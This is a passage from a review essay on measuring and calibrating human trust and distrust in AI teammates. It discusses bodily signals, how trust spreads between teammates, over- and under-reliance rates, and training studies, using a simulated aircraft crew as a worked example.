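The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. With 40 people, a correlation would then have to reach about 0.56 to count as significant, instead of 0.31. Researchers using this threshold would miss most modest relationships. They can instead choose variables using data from one group of people and test them on another.

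The second group has to be different people. With only 12 participants, a feature can easily be higher by chance in those who trust machines more. That coincidence will persist in new trials with the same 12 people, so the feature will improve the predictions and seem to be a real sign of trust. Rindfuss and colleagues found that accuracy stayed similar across their ten models even though LASSO chose different features, which is another reason not to interpret any one feature as a sign of trust.

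### Trust, workload or stress?

When the navigator gives a wrong altitude limit, the camera operator has to arrange a second pass and change her settings. Her heart may beat faster because she trusts the navigator less, because she has more to do, or because she's annoyed.

A signal can correlate with trust even if trust has no effect on it. Suppose heart rate depends on workload alone, with a correlation of 0.8. In a task where the machine's errors create extra work, workload and trust might have a correlation of −0.5. Heart rate and trust would then have a correlation of about −0.4 (0.8 × −0.5). A model trained on this task would seem to work, but if alarms at the operator's own station raised workload and heart rate, its estimate of trust in the machine would fall.

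Gibbs and colleagues found no significant correlation between an eye-based index of mental load and the trust ratings. This offers little support for their suggestion that higher mental load may itself indicate lower trust. Hartzler and colleagues had a similar result for workload in the same simulation.

Richardson and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by measuring trust, workload and situation awareness after every trial. The autonomous system gave bad advice in four of each person's 15 trials, and it also varied in how much it explained and how much it decided for itself. The researchers built a separate model for each of the three measures from the same kinds of signals. For people whose data were not used to build the models, Q² was 0.58 for trust, 0.46 for workload and 0.74 for situation awareness.

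These scores alone don't show that the models distinguish the three. If bad advice lowered trust and raised workload together, both predictions could come from the same underlying reaction. A stricter test would check whether, among trials with the same workload rating, the trust model still predicted which ones had higher trust.

Bodily signals are easier to link to trust when trust changes and workload doesn't. *When robots reshape teams*, a 2026 study of simulated search and rescue, compared teams with a human navigator and teams that included a robot. Mission commanders trusted the navigator less in the teams with a robot, but they reported no significant difference in workload, and the teams found similar numbers of victims. A bodily signal that differed between these teams would be less likely to reflect effort, though it might reflect how working with a robot feels different. Safety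 officers in the same teams reported no significant difference in trust, so researchers would need to score trust separately for each person.

Research on teams like these is scarce. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, which studied two people working with an agent, reported finding no earlier work that used brain sensors to study trust in teams with more than one human. With two people on the team, researchers also have to work out which teammate a signal concerns. The camera operator's skin response, for example, doesn't indicate whether she is worried about the navigator or the pilot.

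### No separate model of distrust

None of these groups trained a model on distrust separately. Rindfuss's, Qin's and Bales's groups each asked for a single trust value, and the lowest answer meant no trust. Gibbs and colleagues used a five-point scale that also ended at the lowest level of trust. A low prediction from any of these models could therefore describe either a newcomer who is undecided or someone who expects sabotage.

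Some data already exist for testing whether bodily signals predict distrust among people with the same trust score. Rindfuss and colleagues and Richardson and colleagues both gave participants the Jian scale after each trial, collecting 288 and 150 questionnaires respectively. The researchers could run the test by calculating separate averages for trust and distrust. Dimoka's brain-imaging study linked distrust to areas involved in intense emotion, which is some reason to look for such a signal. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because the signal might predict how people respond to unfavourably worded statements rather than distrust itself.

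### What live use would need

A working system would have to use fewer sensors. Rindfuss and colleagues accept that nobody could realistically wear all six at work and suggest that one or two might be enough. They haven't yet tested this by removing sensors one at a time.

People's actions may even be more useful than bodily signals. Huertas (2025), in *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes an earlier comparison in which the best predictions for unseen people used neither eye tracking nor background information. Huertas's preferred model used only people's interactions with the system. Its average error for trust was 8.75 points, against 18.19 for always guessing the middle of the scale. Guessing the middle is a weak baseline if most people's ratings are above it, but the model at least needs no equipment on anyone's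 body.

Adjusting for each individual is harder to avoid. A system needs the camera operator's normal heart rate to interpret a high one, so it could record her at rest before the mission. Some of Rindfuss and colleagues' features instead used a person's average over the whole experiment, which isn't available until the experiment ends. The personal models from Qin's, Bales's and Gibbs's groups also need trust ratings from each new user. The camera operator would have to fly a calibration mission in which the navigator made some mistakes, because otherwise the model would have no examples of her low trust.

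Calculating features in blocks adds delay, however fast the computer is. If the blocks last 45 seconds, a wrong altitude limit near the end of one will hardly affect that block's score, and the drop may not appear until the next block ends, almost a minute later. That is soon enough to warn the operator before the next target, but too late for a decision she has to make in 20 seconds. Qin and colleagues point out that a live version of their model could use only past data, but the accuracy they report is for estimates that also used data from later in the recording.

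Using the model live can also change what it measures. Huertas reports limited accuracy for the laboratory's adaptive system, which changed its behaviour in response to live estimates of trust, workload and situation awareness. One possible reason is that its training data came from people working with a system that didn't adapt. If the navigator starts explaining itself whenever the camera operator's score falls, her bodily signals will partly reflect the explanations.

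Finally, the operator has to agree to be monitored. Richardson and colleagues cite research that found construction workers reluctant to use wearable devices because they didn't want to share personal data with managers. An operator whose career depends on her performance has the same reason to worry, and a heart or brain recording used to make a doubtful estimate of trust could also reveal fatigue or illness. Consent would have to cover who sees the data, how long they keep it, and whether she can switch the system off without a penalty. Richardson and colleagues tried to reduce the privacy risk by building models without background information about the operator, but a system that needs a calibration mission from each person would restore much of that risk.

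## How do trust and distrust spread between teammates?

Suppose the pilot writes to the camera operator, "I'd double-check the navigator's altitudes." The camera operator may now trust the navigator less, even though every altitude limit she has received from it so far was correct. A researcher who recorded only her and the navigator would see her trust fall for no apparent reason. The National Academies committee thought that trust depends partly on reputation and gossip, and that this social side may become more prominent as AI systems take on roles of their own. But the committee's diagram of how trust develops includes only two agents, so it can't represent the effect of the pilot's remark.

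### Experience, word of mouth and example

The camera operator can learn how reliable the navigator is directly, by using its altitude limit and seeing whether the photograph is good. She can also hear about it from the pilot, or watch what the pilot does. If the pilot starts asking the navigator to confirm every figure, the camera operator may conclude that the figures are unreliable even if the pilot never says so.

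A pilot's warning about the software can be good evidence, because the pilot may have seen errors that a teammate hasn't. But the warning could also come from one exaggerated mistake or a dislike of working with software, and the teammate often can't tell which.

*You, Me, and the AI* looked at what a human teammate thinks of an AI teammate and how that person behaves towards it. In its two studies, one of them an online experiment with people who had work experience, a human teammate's trust in the AI predicted the participant's own trust in it. The effect disappeared when the human teammate seemed less trustworthy. How much the pilot's warning matters to a camera operator, if it matters at all, could therefore depend on whether the operator respects the pilot.

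Experimenters can control word of mouth by scripting what one teammate says. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource allocation game with an AI and a confederate, a teammate trained by the researchers to express high, neutral or low trust. The researchers wanted to know whether word matching reflects the spread of trust. They found more matching where there was less trust, so matching was not a sign of a comfortable team in this study. They interpret the matching as a response to uncertainty.

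What a teammate says may also change how a person interprets later events. *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team* (Oberhofer, 2025) studied 18 teams, each with three people and a social robot. Trust in the group could raise trust in the robot, and people with more trust also tended to see the robot's actions as better for the group. The reverse seems likely for distrust. After the pilot's warning, the camera operator might mistake an odd but correct altitude limit for an error.

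### Distrust between linked teams

Duan and colleagues interviewed 36 people about how they reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. Their main finding was that a trustworthy source can speed up the spread, which fits the result about respected teammates. Interviews can help explain why people believed a remark, but they can't measure how much it changed their trust. They also miss cases where someone picked up a teammate's suspicion without noticing.

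In an experiment by Duan and colleagues, 40 people in different parts of the United States flew simulated reconnaissance missions with remotely piloted aircraft. They worked in linked pairs of teams, each with two people and an AI teammate. Distrust of the AI teammate spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their attitudes to the AI by working with it, whereas attitudes across the two teams were more easily swayed by distrust passed on by word of mouth.

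People also favoured their own team and were biased against the other, both in how much they trusted whoever was spreading trust or distrust and in how much they trusted each team as a whole.

These two results look inconsistent because people seem to have been more open to rumour from a team they trusted less. They probably had little other information to judge it by. A camera operator who has worked within her own navigator's limits for an hour can compare a warning with what she has seen. She has never worked with the other team's navigator, so even a source she half believes may change her mind about that navigator.

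The sample was small for a study of groups. If participants filled every human role, 40 people make only 10 pairs of linked teams, and the four people in each pair aren't independent because the experiment studied how they influenced one another. With 10 cases, each compared under two conditions, a difference must be about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The finding that distrust spreads more easily than trust is plausible, but the effect may not be as strong in other teams.

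### A rule for updating trust

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, turned the process into arithmetic. Their Trust Inference and Propagation model keeps two running totals for each person's view of each machine, α for favourable experience and β for unfavourable. Expected trust is the favourable share:

trust = α / (α + β).

When the person uses the machine herself, a success adds s to α and a failure adds f to β. When she learns how much a teammate trusts the machine, the model compares that figure with her own trust:

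- if the teammate trusts it more, α grows by ŝ × w × (teammate's trust − her trust);
- if the teammate trusts it less, β grows by f̂ × w × (her trust − teammate's trust).

Here w is her trust in the teammate. The other four weights describe how strongly she reacts to each kind of experience, and researchers estimate them from her ratings.

Suppose the camera operator has α = 16 and β = 4, so her trust in the navigator is 0.80. She trusts the pilot at 0.9, and the pilot trusts the navigator at only 0.3, 0.5 less than she does. With an invented f̂ of 6, the pilot's warning adds 6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.7, to β, and her trust falls to 16/22.7, or 0.70. If she had instead received a wrong altitude limit herself, with f = 3, her trust would have fallen to 16/23, also 0.70. Researchers could not tell from her rating alone whether she had received a wrong limit or a warning from the pilot.

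In this model, the more experience she has, the less a warning changes her trust. With ten times as much experience (α = 160, β = 40), the same warning would lower her trust only to 0.79. Someone in another team might also start at 0.80 but on little evidence, say α = 3.2 and β = 0.8, and have a trust of only 0.5 in the pilot. The warning would lower that person's trust to 0.58. Duan and colleagues found this pattern across teams.

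The rule also suggests how long repair might take. If each correct limit adds 1 to α, the camera operator needs 11 correct limits to get back from 0.70 to 0.80, or about one mission's worth of targets. Reassurance from the pilot would do much less, raising the camera operator's trust by less than 0.01 if the pilot's own trust recovered to 0.9 and ŝ were 2. These figures depend on the invented weights, but they suggest a practical problem. A navigator that apologises to the pilot for a mistake does nothing to repair the camera operator's trust, because she heard about the mistake but not the apology. Repair strategies would have to reach everyone who heard about the mistake. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations*, which proposed research questions about linked teams, noted that researchers were already trying out repair strategies borrowed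 from work on automation.

To test the model, the researchers had 15 pairs of people detect threats with two drones over 15 sessions. *Enabling Team of Teams* (2023), a longer account of the model, reports that it tracked people's trust with significantly less error than a version that used only direct experience. Some of that advantage may come from the model's two extra weights, since adding weights usually improves the fit to the ratings used to estimate them. Comparing the models on sessions left out of the fitting would be a stricter test. Still, a model with only direct experience can't explain why someone's trust in a drone changes when she hasn't been using it, so the second route probably adds something.

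The rule requires the pilot's trust as a number, but a remark in a chat only hints at that number. The rule also doesn't distinguish between what the pilot says and what the pilot does. Finally, it assumes that hearing from a teammate can only move a person's trust towards that teammate's level, so two mildly suspicious people can't talk each other into deep suspicion, though most of us have seen this happen.

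### Do teammates end up agreeing?

*Enabling Team of Teams* includes a proof that trust converges after repeated direct and indirect experience. A 2026 agent-based model in Renata and Lee's *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* seems to contradict this, because the simulated teammates' trust did not move towards similar values. The model simulates each team member individually, and the team's behaviour emerges from what they do. Members have their own experiences with the automation, talk to each other and take turns, and chance affects what happens next.

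Much of the contradiction goes away once we separate two meanings of "converge". A person's trust can settle at a steady value without matching anyone else's. Take a navigator that is right nine times in ten, and two people who learn only from direct experience. For each limit, α grows by 0.9s on average and β by 0.1f, so trust approaches

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1f).

With s = 1 and f = 3, the camera operator's trust settles at 0.75. A pilot who reacts equally to successes and failures (s = f = 1) settles at 0.90. If they also compare opinions after every limit, with the same indirect weights as before and trust in each other of 0.9, the operator settles at about 0.76 and the pilot at about 0.79. Talking brings them much closer, but it also moves the pilot, whose trust had matched the navigator's actual reliability, into under-trust.

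Renata and Lee also claim that trust may be contingent, meaning that small early differences lead to different outcomes. A convergent process, by contrast, ends in much the same place whatever happened at the start. If trust is contingent, a camera operator who happens to see the navigator make an error in her first ten minutes might avoid it afterwards and so never see it do well. An identical operator who happened to see no error in that time would keep using the navigator and come to trust it.

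They point out that studies assuming convergence typically last hours or days, too short to show what would happen on something like a deep-space mission. Their model's behaviour is consistent with data from human participants, but this is modest support because the simple rule above can also leave two teammates at different levels if it gives them different weights. Better evidence would come from many teams that start out alike and work with identical machines for months. If trust is contingent, the differences between the teams should grow.

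### Friends and strangers

In the propagation model, a remark has more influence when it comes from a trusted teammate, so news about a machine should spread faster between friends. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compared friends with strangers in a similar task, with 64 people in pairs, 15 sessions and two drones of varying reliability. Participants rated the drones they had used and those they knew about only indirectly. Friends trusted each other considerably more than strangers did, but trust spread in both kinds of pair, and the amount of spread did not differ significantly.

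This doesn't refute the model, because the expected difference is small. If friends trust each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.7, the pilot's warning in the earlier example lowers the camera operator's trust by 0.10 between friends and 0.08 between strangers. A study of 32 pairs could easily miss a difference of about 0.02. The result may also depend on what people mean by trusting a friend. They can be sure that a friend is honest and on their side without thinking that the friend is a good judge of drones, and only confidence in the friend's judgment gives them a reason to accept the friend's opinion of one. A researcher could ask about the two beliefs separately.

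### Why distrust might spread faster

The propagation model has a single scale and can produce the faster spread of distrust in two ways, so this result alone doesn't show that distrust is a separate attitude.

People may react more strongly to bad reports than to good ones, which would make f̂ larger than ŝ. Suppose a camera operator's trust starts at 0.50, with α and β both 10. With the weights used above, a pilot whose trust is 0.1 lowers the operator's trust by 0.05, while a pilot whose trust is 0.9 raises it by only 0.02. Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in how people react to direct experience of a software aid.

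The starting level can also create a difference without any such imbalance. Suppose ŝ and f̂ are both 6, and the camera operator starts at 0.80 as before. A pilot at 1.0 raises her trust by 0.01, while a pilot at 0.6 lowers it by 0.04. Both pilots are 0.20 away from her starting level, but the bad report has four times the effect because her trust is already high. Ratings near the top of an ordinary scale have the same problem. Before concluding that distrust spreads more easily, researchers should check that ratings could rise as much after praise as they could fall after complaints.

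Treating trust and distrust as two dimensions can explain why distrust spreads faster just as easily as treating them as one. If distrust has its own level, separate from trust, warnings might raise it more than praise raises trust. The speed of spread therefore can't show which account is right, because the accounts differ over whether one attitude can change without the other.

### Which person, which target, which moment

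In two linked teams, each with two people and one machine, each of the four people has an attitude toward five others. That makes 20 attitudes, or 40 ratings if trust and distrust are rated separately. Collecting all of them every few minutes would ruin the mission, but leaving out the wrong ones would hide the spread. To study the pilot's warning, a researcher needs the pilot's trust in the navigator, the camera operator's trust in the navigator, and the camera operator's trust in the pilot. The difference between the first two drives the spread.

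The interactive hybrid CTA score was designed to respond to the spread of distrust, but it has only one value for each pair of teammates. A fall in the value for the camera operator and the navigator wouldn't show whether the distrust started with the pilot.

A person's trust in one machine can also affect their trust in another. Chung and Yang (2026), in *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST) in Multi-Agent Human–Agent Teams*, studied how people's trust in a whole system biases their trust in its parts. People varied a lot, but assimilation, in which views of different agents become more alike, was more common than contrast, in which they move apart. If one program flew the aircraft and another navigated, a wrong altitude limit might lower the camera operator's trust in both, even if no teammate mentioned it. A single rating of "the system" wouldn't show this, so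 she should rate each machine by name.

When to collect trust ratings depends on what each teammate knew and when. Suppose the navigator sends a wrong limit to the pilot alone at minute 12. The pilot asks it to confirm the figure in a chat that the camera operator can read, then warns the operator at minute 14. At minute 17, the operator receives a correct limit of her own. Collecting her ratings at minutes 11, 13, 15 and 18 would separate the effects of the chat, the warning and her own experience with the navigator.

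| When her trust in the navigator falls | What happened in between | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Between minutes 11 and 13 | The pilot questioned a figure where she could see it | Observed behaviour |
| Between minutes 13 and 15 | The pilot warned her | Word of mouth |
| Between minutes 15 and 18 | She received a correct limit | Direct experience, interpreted in the light of the warning |

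The log also has to keep the text of the messages, not just their times. Rating the navigator may make a pilot more likely to mention it to the camera operator, so frequent ratings could cause some of the conversations researchers are trying to measure. Some teams should therefore fly with ratings from the camera operator only, so that researchers can check whether asking the pilot for ratings makes warnings more common.

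## Which methods help people rely on AI correctly?

Well-timed ratings might show that the camera operator's trust in the navigator fell from 80 to 50 after the pilot's warning, but not whether the fall improved her calibration. Judging that requires comparing her trust with how trustworthy the navigator was at that moment.

The amount of trust an AI deserves can change within a mission. Suppose its altitude limits are right 95 per cent of the time over flat ground but only 50 per cent over hills, where its database is out of date. With eight targets on flat ground and four in the hills, it is right 80 per cent of the time on average. An operator whose trust stays at 80 per cent matches that average, but trusts the AI slightly too little over flat ground and far too much over the hills.

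Even this comparison is inexact, because 80 points of trust aren't the same as an 80 per cent chance of being right. A researcher could ask "How many of the next ten limits will be right?", which gives an answer in the same units as reliability. Or she could look at which limits the operator accepts instead of measuring the operator's attitude.

### Two operators who accept equally often

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each be written as a rate:

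over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Suppose two camera operators, Ana and Beth, each receive 100 altitude limits, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Right limits accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong limits accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of all limits accepted | 80% | 80% |
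| Over-reliance | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |

Beth accepts 80 per cent of the navigator's right limits and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so she does no better than chance at telling them apart. Anyone who counted only acceptances would miss this and call the two people equal, and probably both well calibrated, because each accepts 80 per cent of the advice from a navigator that is right 80 per cent of the time.

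The difference matters when mistakes take up time. Suppose rejecting a limit means checking it, which takes 20 seconds and always reveals any error, while accepting a wrong limit leads to a two-minute second pass. Ana and Beth both make 20 checks. Ana also makes 4 second passes and loses about 15 minutes in all. Beth makes 16 and loses about 39 minutes, barely less than the 40 she would lose by accepting everything. Checking every limit would be faster for her, at 33 minutes.

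If a check took only 5 seconds, even Ana would do better to check everything, so no pair of rates is correct for every task. A high over-reliance rate isn't always the operator's fault. If the wrong limits look the same as the right ones and she has no way to check, accepting them all may be the best she can do, even though her over-reliance rate will be 100 per cent.

Measuring these rates also takes many missions. A navigator that is right 80 per cent of the time sends two or three wrong limits in a mission with 12 targets, so it would take eight or nine missions to fill in the table. Even then, Ana's 20 per cent is based on only 20 wrong limits, and her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. If the navigator were right 95 per cent of the time, collecting 20 wrong limits would take about 33 missions. Researchers can use the rates to judge a display or a training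 course across many people, but not to warn one operator before her next target. For that they would need a measure that changes sooner, which is the best practical reason to want a valid real-time measure of trust.

### The same mistakes, counted three ways

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from AI. They argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on the advice appropriately, partly because someone may trust a system highly just for agreeing with her. They also found that researchers disagree about how to count appropriate reliance.

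Ten of the studies compare the advice with the final decision, as the rates for Ana and Beth do. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues (2023), who also record the person's answer before they see the advice. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

Schemmer and colleagues wanted the person's earlier answer because someone who accepts correct advice may already have reached the same conclusion. They therefore consider only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. They measure how often people switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

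Suppose Ana had estimated each altitude limit before seeing the navigator's figure. In the 80 cases where the navigator was right, her estimate already matched its figure 70 times. In the other 10, she switched to its figure 6 times and kept her own wrong one 4 times. In the 20 cases where the navigator was wrong, she had made the same error twice. In the other 18, she kept her own right answer 16 times and switched to the navigator's wrong one twice.

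| What the count is divided by | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All right advice, or all wrong advice | 4/80 = 5% | 4/20 = 20% |
| All initial disagreements, as in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review | 4/28 = 14% | 2/28 = 7% |
| Disagreements where the advice was right, or where it was wrong | 4/10 = 40% | 2/18 = 11% |

Ana's main fault is accepting bad advice if we use the top row, but ignoring good advice if we use either of the other two. A designer would add warnings in the first case and reassurance in the second, even though the operator and the 100 decisions are the same. A percentage for "over-reliance" is therefore hard to use unless the researchers give the denominator.

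The bottom row is the most informative when a person can form her own opinion, because it covers the cases where the advice could change the outcome. It doesn't suit the altitude limits in the RPAS testbed, which the camera operator normally gets from the navigator and has no basis for estimating herself. In 20 of the 22 reviewed studies, the procedure had two or more steps, and people usually decided before seeing the advice. Deciding first may reduce the over-reliance that the procedure is meant to measure, because the review lists cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice, among the interventions that improved reliance.

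These results also may not apply to a team because twenty of the studies used novices, seven simulated the AI, and most treated each decision as a separate event. Raees and Papangelis report that little research has tracked how reliance develops over repeated interactions. One of the 2025 studies they include, by Swaroop and colleagues, concerns adapting AI assistance to a person's over-reliance rate, which at least targets reliance rather than a trust score.

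They also point out that there is often no single right answer to compare generative AI's output with. If an assistant drafts a flight plan over several turns, the operator might keep the route, change an altitude and overlook a wrong speed. A researcher would have to record whether the operator accepted each part of the plan at every turn, and have someone judge whether that part was right. Comparing early turns with late ones would show whether the operator was learning where the assistant fails or had stopped checking.

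### Cognitive task analysis or questionnaires?

The 2023 paper on interactive hybrid CTA did not compare its score with questionnaires from the same teams, so the table relies on separate evidence about each method rather than a direct comparison.

| | Measures based on CTA | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Infer an attitude from team activity | Ask the person about her attitude |
| Time resolution | Every second or event, though a long window blurs changes | From about 30 seconds to once a mission |
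| Interruption | None during the task | Seconds for one question, minutes for a full scale |
| Locating the cause | Show which event came before a change in activity | Need ratings around the event, or a question about the reason |
| Trust and distrust | The published score has one value for each pair | Can ask about both, though item wording may exaggerate the split |
| Labour | Heavy before the first mission, light afterwards | Light to prepare, but operators have to answer every time |
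| New tasks | Need a new analysis | Can often reuse the questions, though some suit teams badly |
| Evidence of validity | Example graphs from two teams | Many studies, which also show bias and disagreement between scales |

In a cockpit, CTA has finer time resolution than a questionnaire and interrupts the crew less, but evidence of validity matters more. The published CTA score may mostly reflect how varied a pair's own activity is, and if so, updating it every second helps little. Questionnaires have their own faults, but they let a camera operator report that she expects the navigator to cause harm. A researcher who wants to know her attitude and can use only one of the two methods should use a questionnaire.

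Someone who favours CTA could reply that what matters is whether Ana uses good advice and rejects bad advice, not her attitude. This is a strong reply, but it supports a different use of CTA from the one in the 2023 paper. To calculate Ana's rates, a researcher needs a list of decisions that records whether each altitude limit was right and whether she accepted it. In an online experiment the participant clicks a button, but the RPAS testbed has no button for accepting an altitude limit. The camera operator accepts one by setting up her camera without asking anybody, and rejects it, or at least suspends judgement, by asking the pilot to confirm.

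Someone has to decide which log entries count as accepting and which as checking, and how long to wait before concluding that no message is coming. A task analysis can supply these rules, which a questionnaire can't. For correct reliance, the list of decisions may be more useful than any score researchers compute from the team's activity.

Which method takes less work also depends on how often the task will be repeated. For a laboratory planning one experiment, a questionnaire takes less work than an analysis. But an air force that expects to fly the same kind of mission a thousand times can reuse one analysis for all of them, whereas its operators would have to answer the questions every time.

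Finding the cause of a change may take both methods. For example, the log may show that the pilot's warning and an alarm at the camera operator's own station both came just before she started checking limits. In that case, only she can say which of them mattered.

A fair comparison would use the same warning for both methods, such as "Check this limit." Some teams would get it when a CTA-based score suggested over-trust, others when the operator's ratings did, and others at random times. The random warnings are needed because any warning might make people more careful for a while. The better method would be the one whose teams accepted fewer wrong limits without rejecting many more correct ones.

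### Using them together

Researchers could combine logs with ratings. They could start with a task analysis that lists the moments when the camera operator has to accept or check a limit, and the log entries that show what she did. During some missions, they would ask her for brief ratings of trust and distrust at a sample of those moments.

The best time to ask her is after she has acted but before she sees the photograph, because the result could influence her answer, as it did in Yang and colleagues' memory test. After the mission, the researchers compare each limit with the true limit to see whether she was right to accept it or check it.

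Her behaviour is then enough to count the mistakes. The ratings help to explain them, and different explanations call for different remedies.

| Mistake | Trust at the time | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong limit | High | She didn't know where the navigator fails | Mark the areas where its data are poor |
| Accepted a wrong limit | Low | She had no time or means to check | Send the limit earlier, or make checking quicker |
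| Rejected a right limit | Low | She underestimates the navigator | Show its record on similar targets |
| Rejected a right limit | High | She was following a rule or a habit | Review the training and procedures |

Warnings about the navigator won't stop an operator from accepting wrong limits if she has no time to check them. A researcher who had only the log would probably warn her anyway, while one who had only her trust ratings would see low trust in an unreliable navigator, conclude that her trust was well calibrated, and do nothing.

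### A training experiment with 30 teams

A good measurement is useful only if somebody can act on it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tried to improve trust and communication through training. They worked with 30 three-member teams on the RPAS testbed, again with a hidden experimenter as the pilot. (Bhatti's chat data probably come from the same experiment.)

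Ten teams received calibration training. They learned from slides that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent. In their practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again. Another ten teams received coordination training, in which the practice pilot sent its information early and asked for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten had only basic training. Every team then flew the same five missions, four of which contained failures.

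After the fifth mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with "I trusted the pilot" than teams with basic training (p = 0.002) or coordination training (p = 0.049). Answers to longer questions about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly. Calibration training also did not improve performance over basic training, although the researchers had expected it to help teams overcome the pilot's failures.

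Coordination training did help with those failures (p = 0.024 against basic training), but it did not significantly increase trust. The researchers had expected it to help with equipment failures instead, where it made no detectable difference. Teams with this training also processed targets more efficiently, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the test has 934 degrees of freedom and the experiment had only 30 teams.

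McNeese and colleagues had earlier found that trust was related to team performance on this testbed. If higher trust caused better performance, calibration training should have improved both. With ten teams per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in performance. But judging the two courses by the single trust question would have favored calibration training, which had no measurable benefit to the team's work.

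Johnson and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as a sign that calibration training worked. However, the pilot followed the same script in every mission after training, so it deserved the same trust from every group. Since the ratings differed between groups, the groups can't all have been calibrated, and the trust questions don't show which was closest. Measuring how often each group over-relied and under-relied on the pilot's messages would have helped to identify it.

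Good performance doesn't prove correct reliance either. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues describe a 2020 live-fire exercise at Fort Carson with crewed vehicles and uncrewed armed ones. The crews often reached qualifying scores, although they reported low to moderate trust and chose to do many tasks by hand. The technology was at an early stage, so they may have been right to avoid it, but they might also have scored higher by using it. To find out, researchers would have to know how well the automation would have done the tasks the crews did by hand.

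Some ways to improve reliance need no measure of trust. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions with positive results. They list showing the AI's uncertainty, and two common styles of explanation, among those with no effect. Their list gives the direction of the results but not their size, so it can't show which intervention works best. Cognitive forcing and second opinions both give people a reason to examine the advice itself, which Beth fails to do.

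### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams should keep trust sufficient for the mission instead of repairing it after every loss. They call this satisficing. When trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control over the robot so that the task requires less trust.

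Suppose the camera operator's trust in the navigator has dropped to 60. A routine target requires trust of 50, so nobody needs to do anything. The next target lies beside a restricted zone and requires 80. The navigator could send explanations until her trust recovered, but it would be quicker for a person to read the altitude limit from a chart. The team could then photograph the target even though her trust was still at 60.

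Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree, before a mission, on when control will shift between people and robots. For example, a slow rover mapping an empty building might keep full autonomy, while a person would take more control of an unreliable drone near civilians. During the mission, robots would estimate people's trust from signs such as how they move and how much they delegate. Webb and Hunt would not use survey pop-ups in real high-risk missions, but accept that pop-ups could help calibrate the less obtrusive measures in experiments. The framework is an outline, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

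An operator can have enough trust for a task even if the robot doesn't deserve it. If her trust is 85 and the target requires 80, her trust is sufficient, but it is also dangerous if the navigator is right only half the time in that area. Webb and Hunt allow for this with "trust dampening", such as a timely warning about the robot's limits. But the team can't know when to dampen trust unless it also estimates the robot's reliability. The table combines whether trust is sufficient with whether it is deserved.

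| | The navigator is reliable enough for the task | The navigator isn't reliable enough |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust is sufficient | Carry on | Warn her, or give a person control |
| Her trust is too low | Show her evidence of its reliability, or give a person control | Give a person control, and leave her trust alone |

Automatic trust repair would do the most damage in the bottom right cell. Webb and Hunt list manual overrides and closer monitoring among the signs of falling trust that could prompt a robot to start repairing it. If the camera operator overrides the navigator because its limit is wrong, a repair message would discourage a correct decision. The system should check whether the override was right before it responds.

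There is still good reason to raise people's trust in an AI when they trust it less than it deserves. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, note that trust in human teams reduces the need for time-consuming monitoring and supports communication. An operator who checks every limit never accepts a wrong one, but may have little attention left for the camera.

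### When distrust is worth keeping

None of these rates accounts for whether the system's purpose is acceptable. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that a person may have good reason to distrust a system that does exactly what its designers intended. In their example, a health insurer uses AI to estimate people's risk of illness and raises some premiums as a result. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer can reasonably distrust it because the insurer earns more if the system overestimates her risk, because she can't see how the score works, or because she thinks a machine shouldn't make such a decision.

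Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. A system could therefore be right 95 per cent of the time and still deserve distrust. For example, if commanders used the navigator's records to decide whom to dismiss, the camera operator could rely on the navigator's altitude limits and still have good reason to be wary of having it on the team.

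The case that distrust improves accuracy is more mixed. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments in which people in a distrustful state of mind considered more alternatives and did better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. They also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo's warning that distrust makes people disbelieve correct information.

In Beth's case, the two effects can nearly cancel out. If a general warning makes her accept 60 per cent of all limits instead of 80, her over-reliance falls from 80 to 60 per cent, but her under-reliance rises from 20 to 40 per cent. With 20-second checks and two-minute second passes, she loses 37 minutes instead of 39. She needs to know which limits to doubt. Mayo recommends pausing to consider whether information is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, but this helps only people who know enough about the subject to judge.

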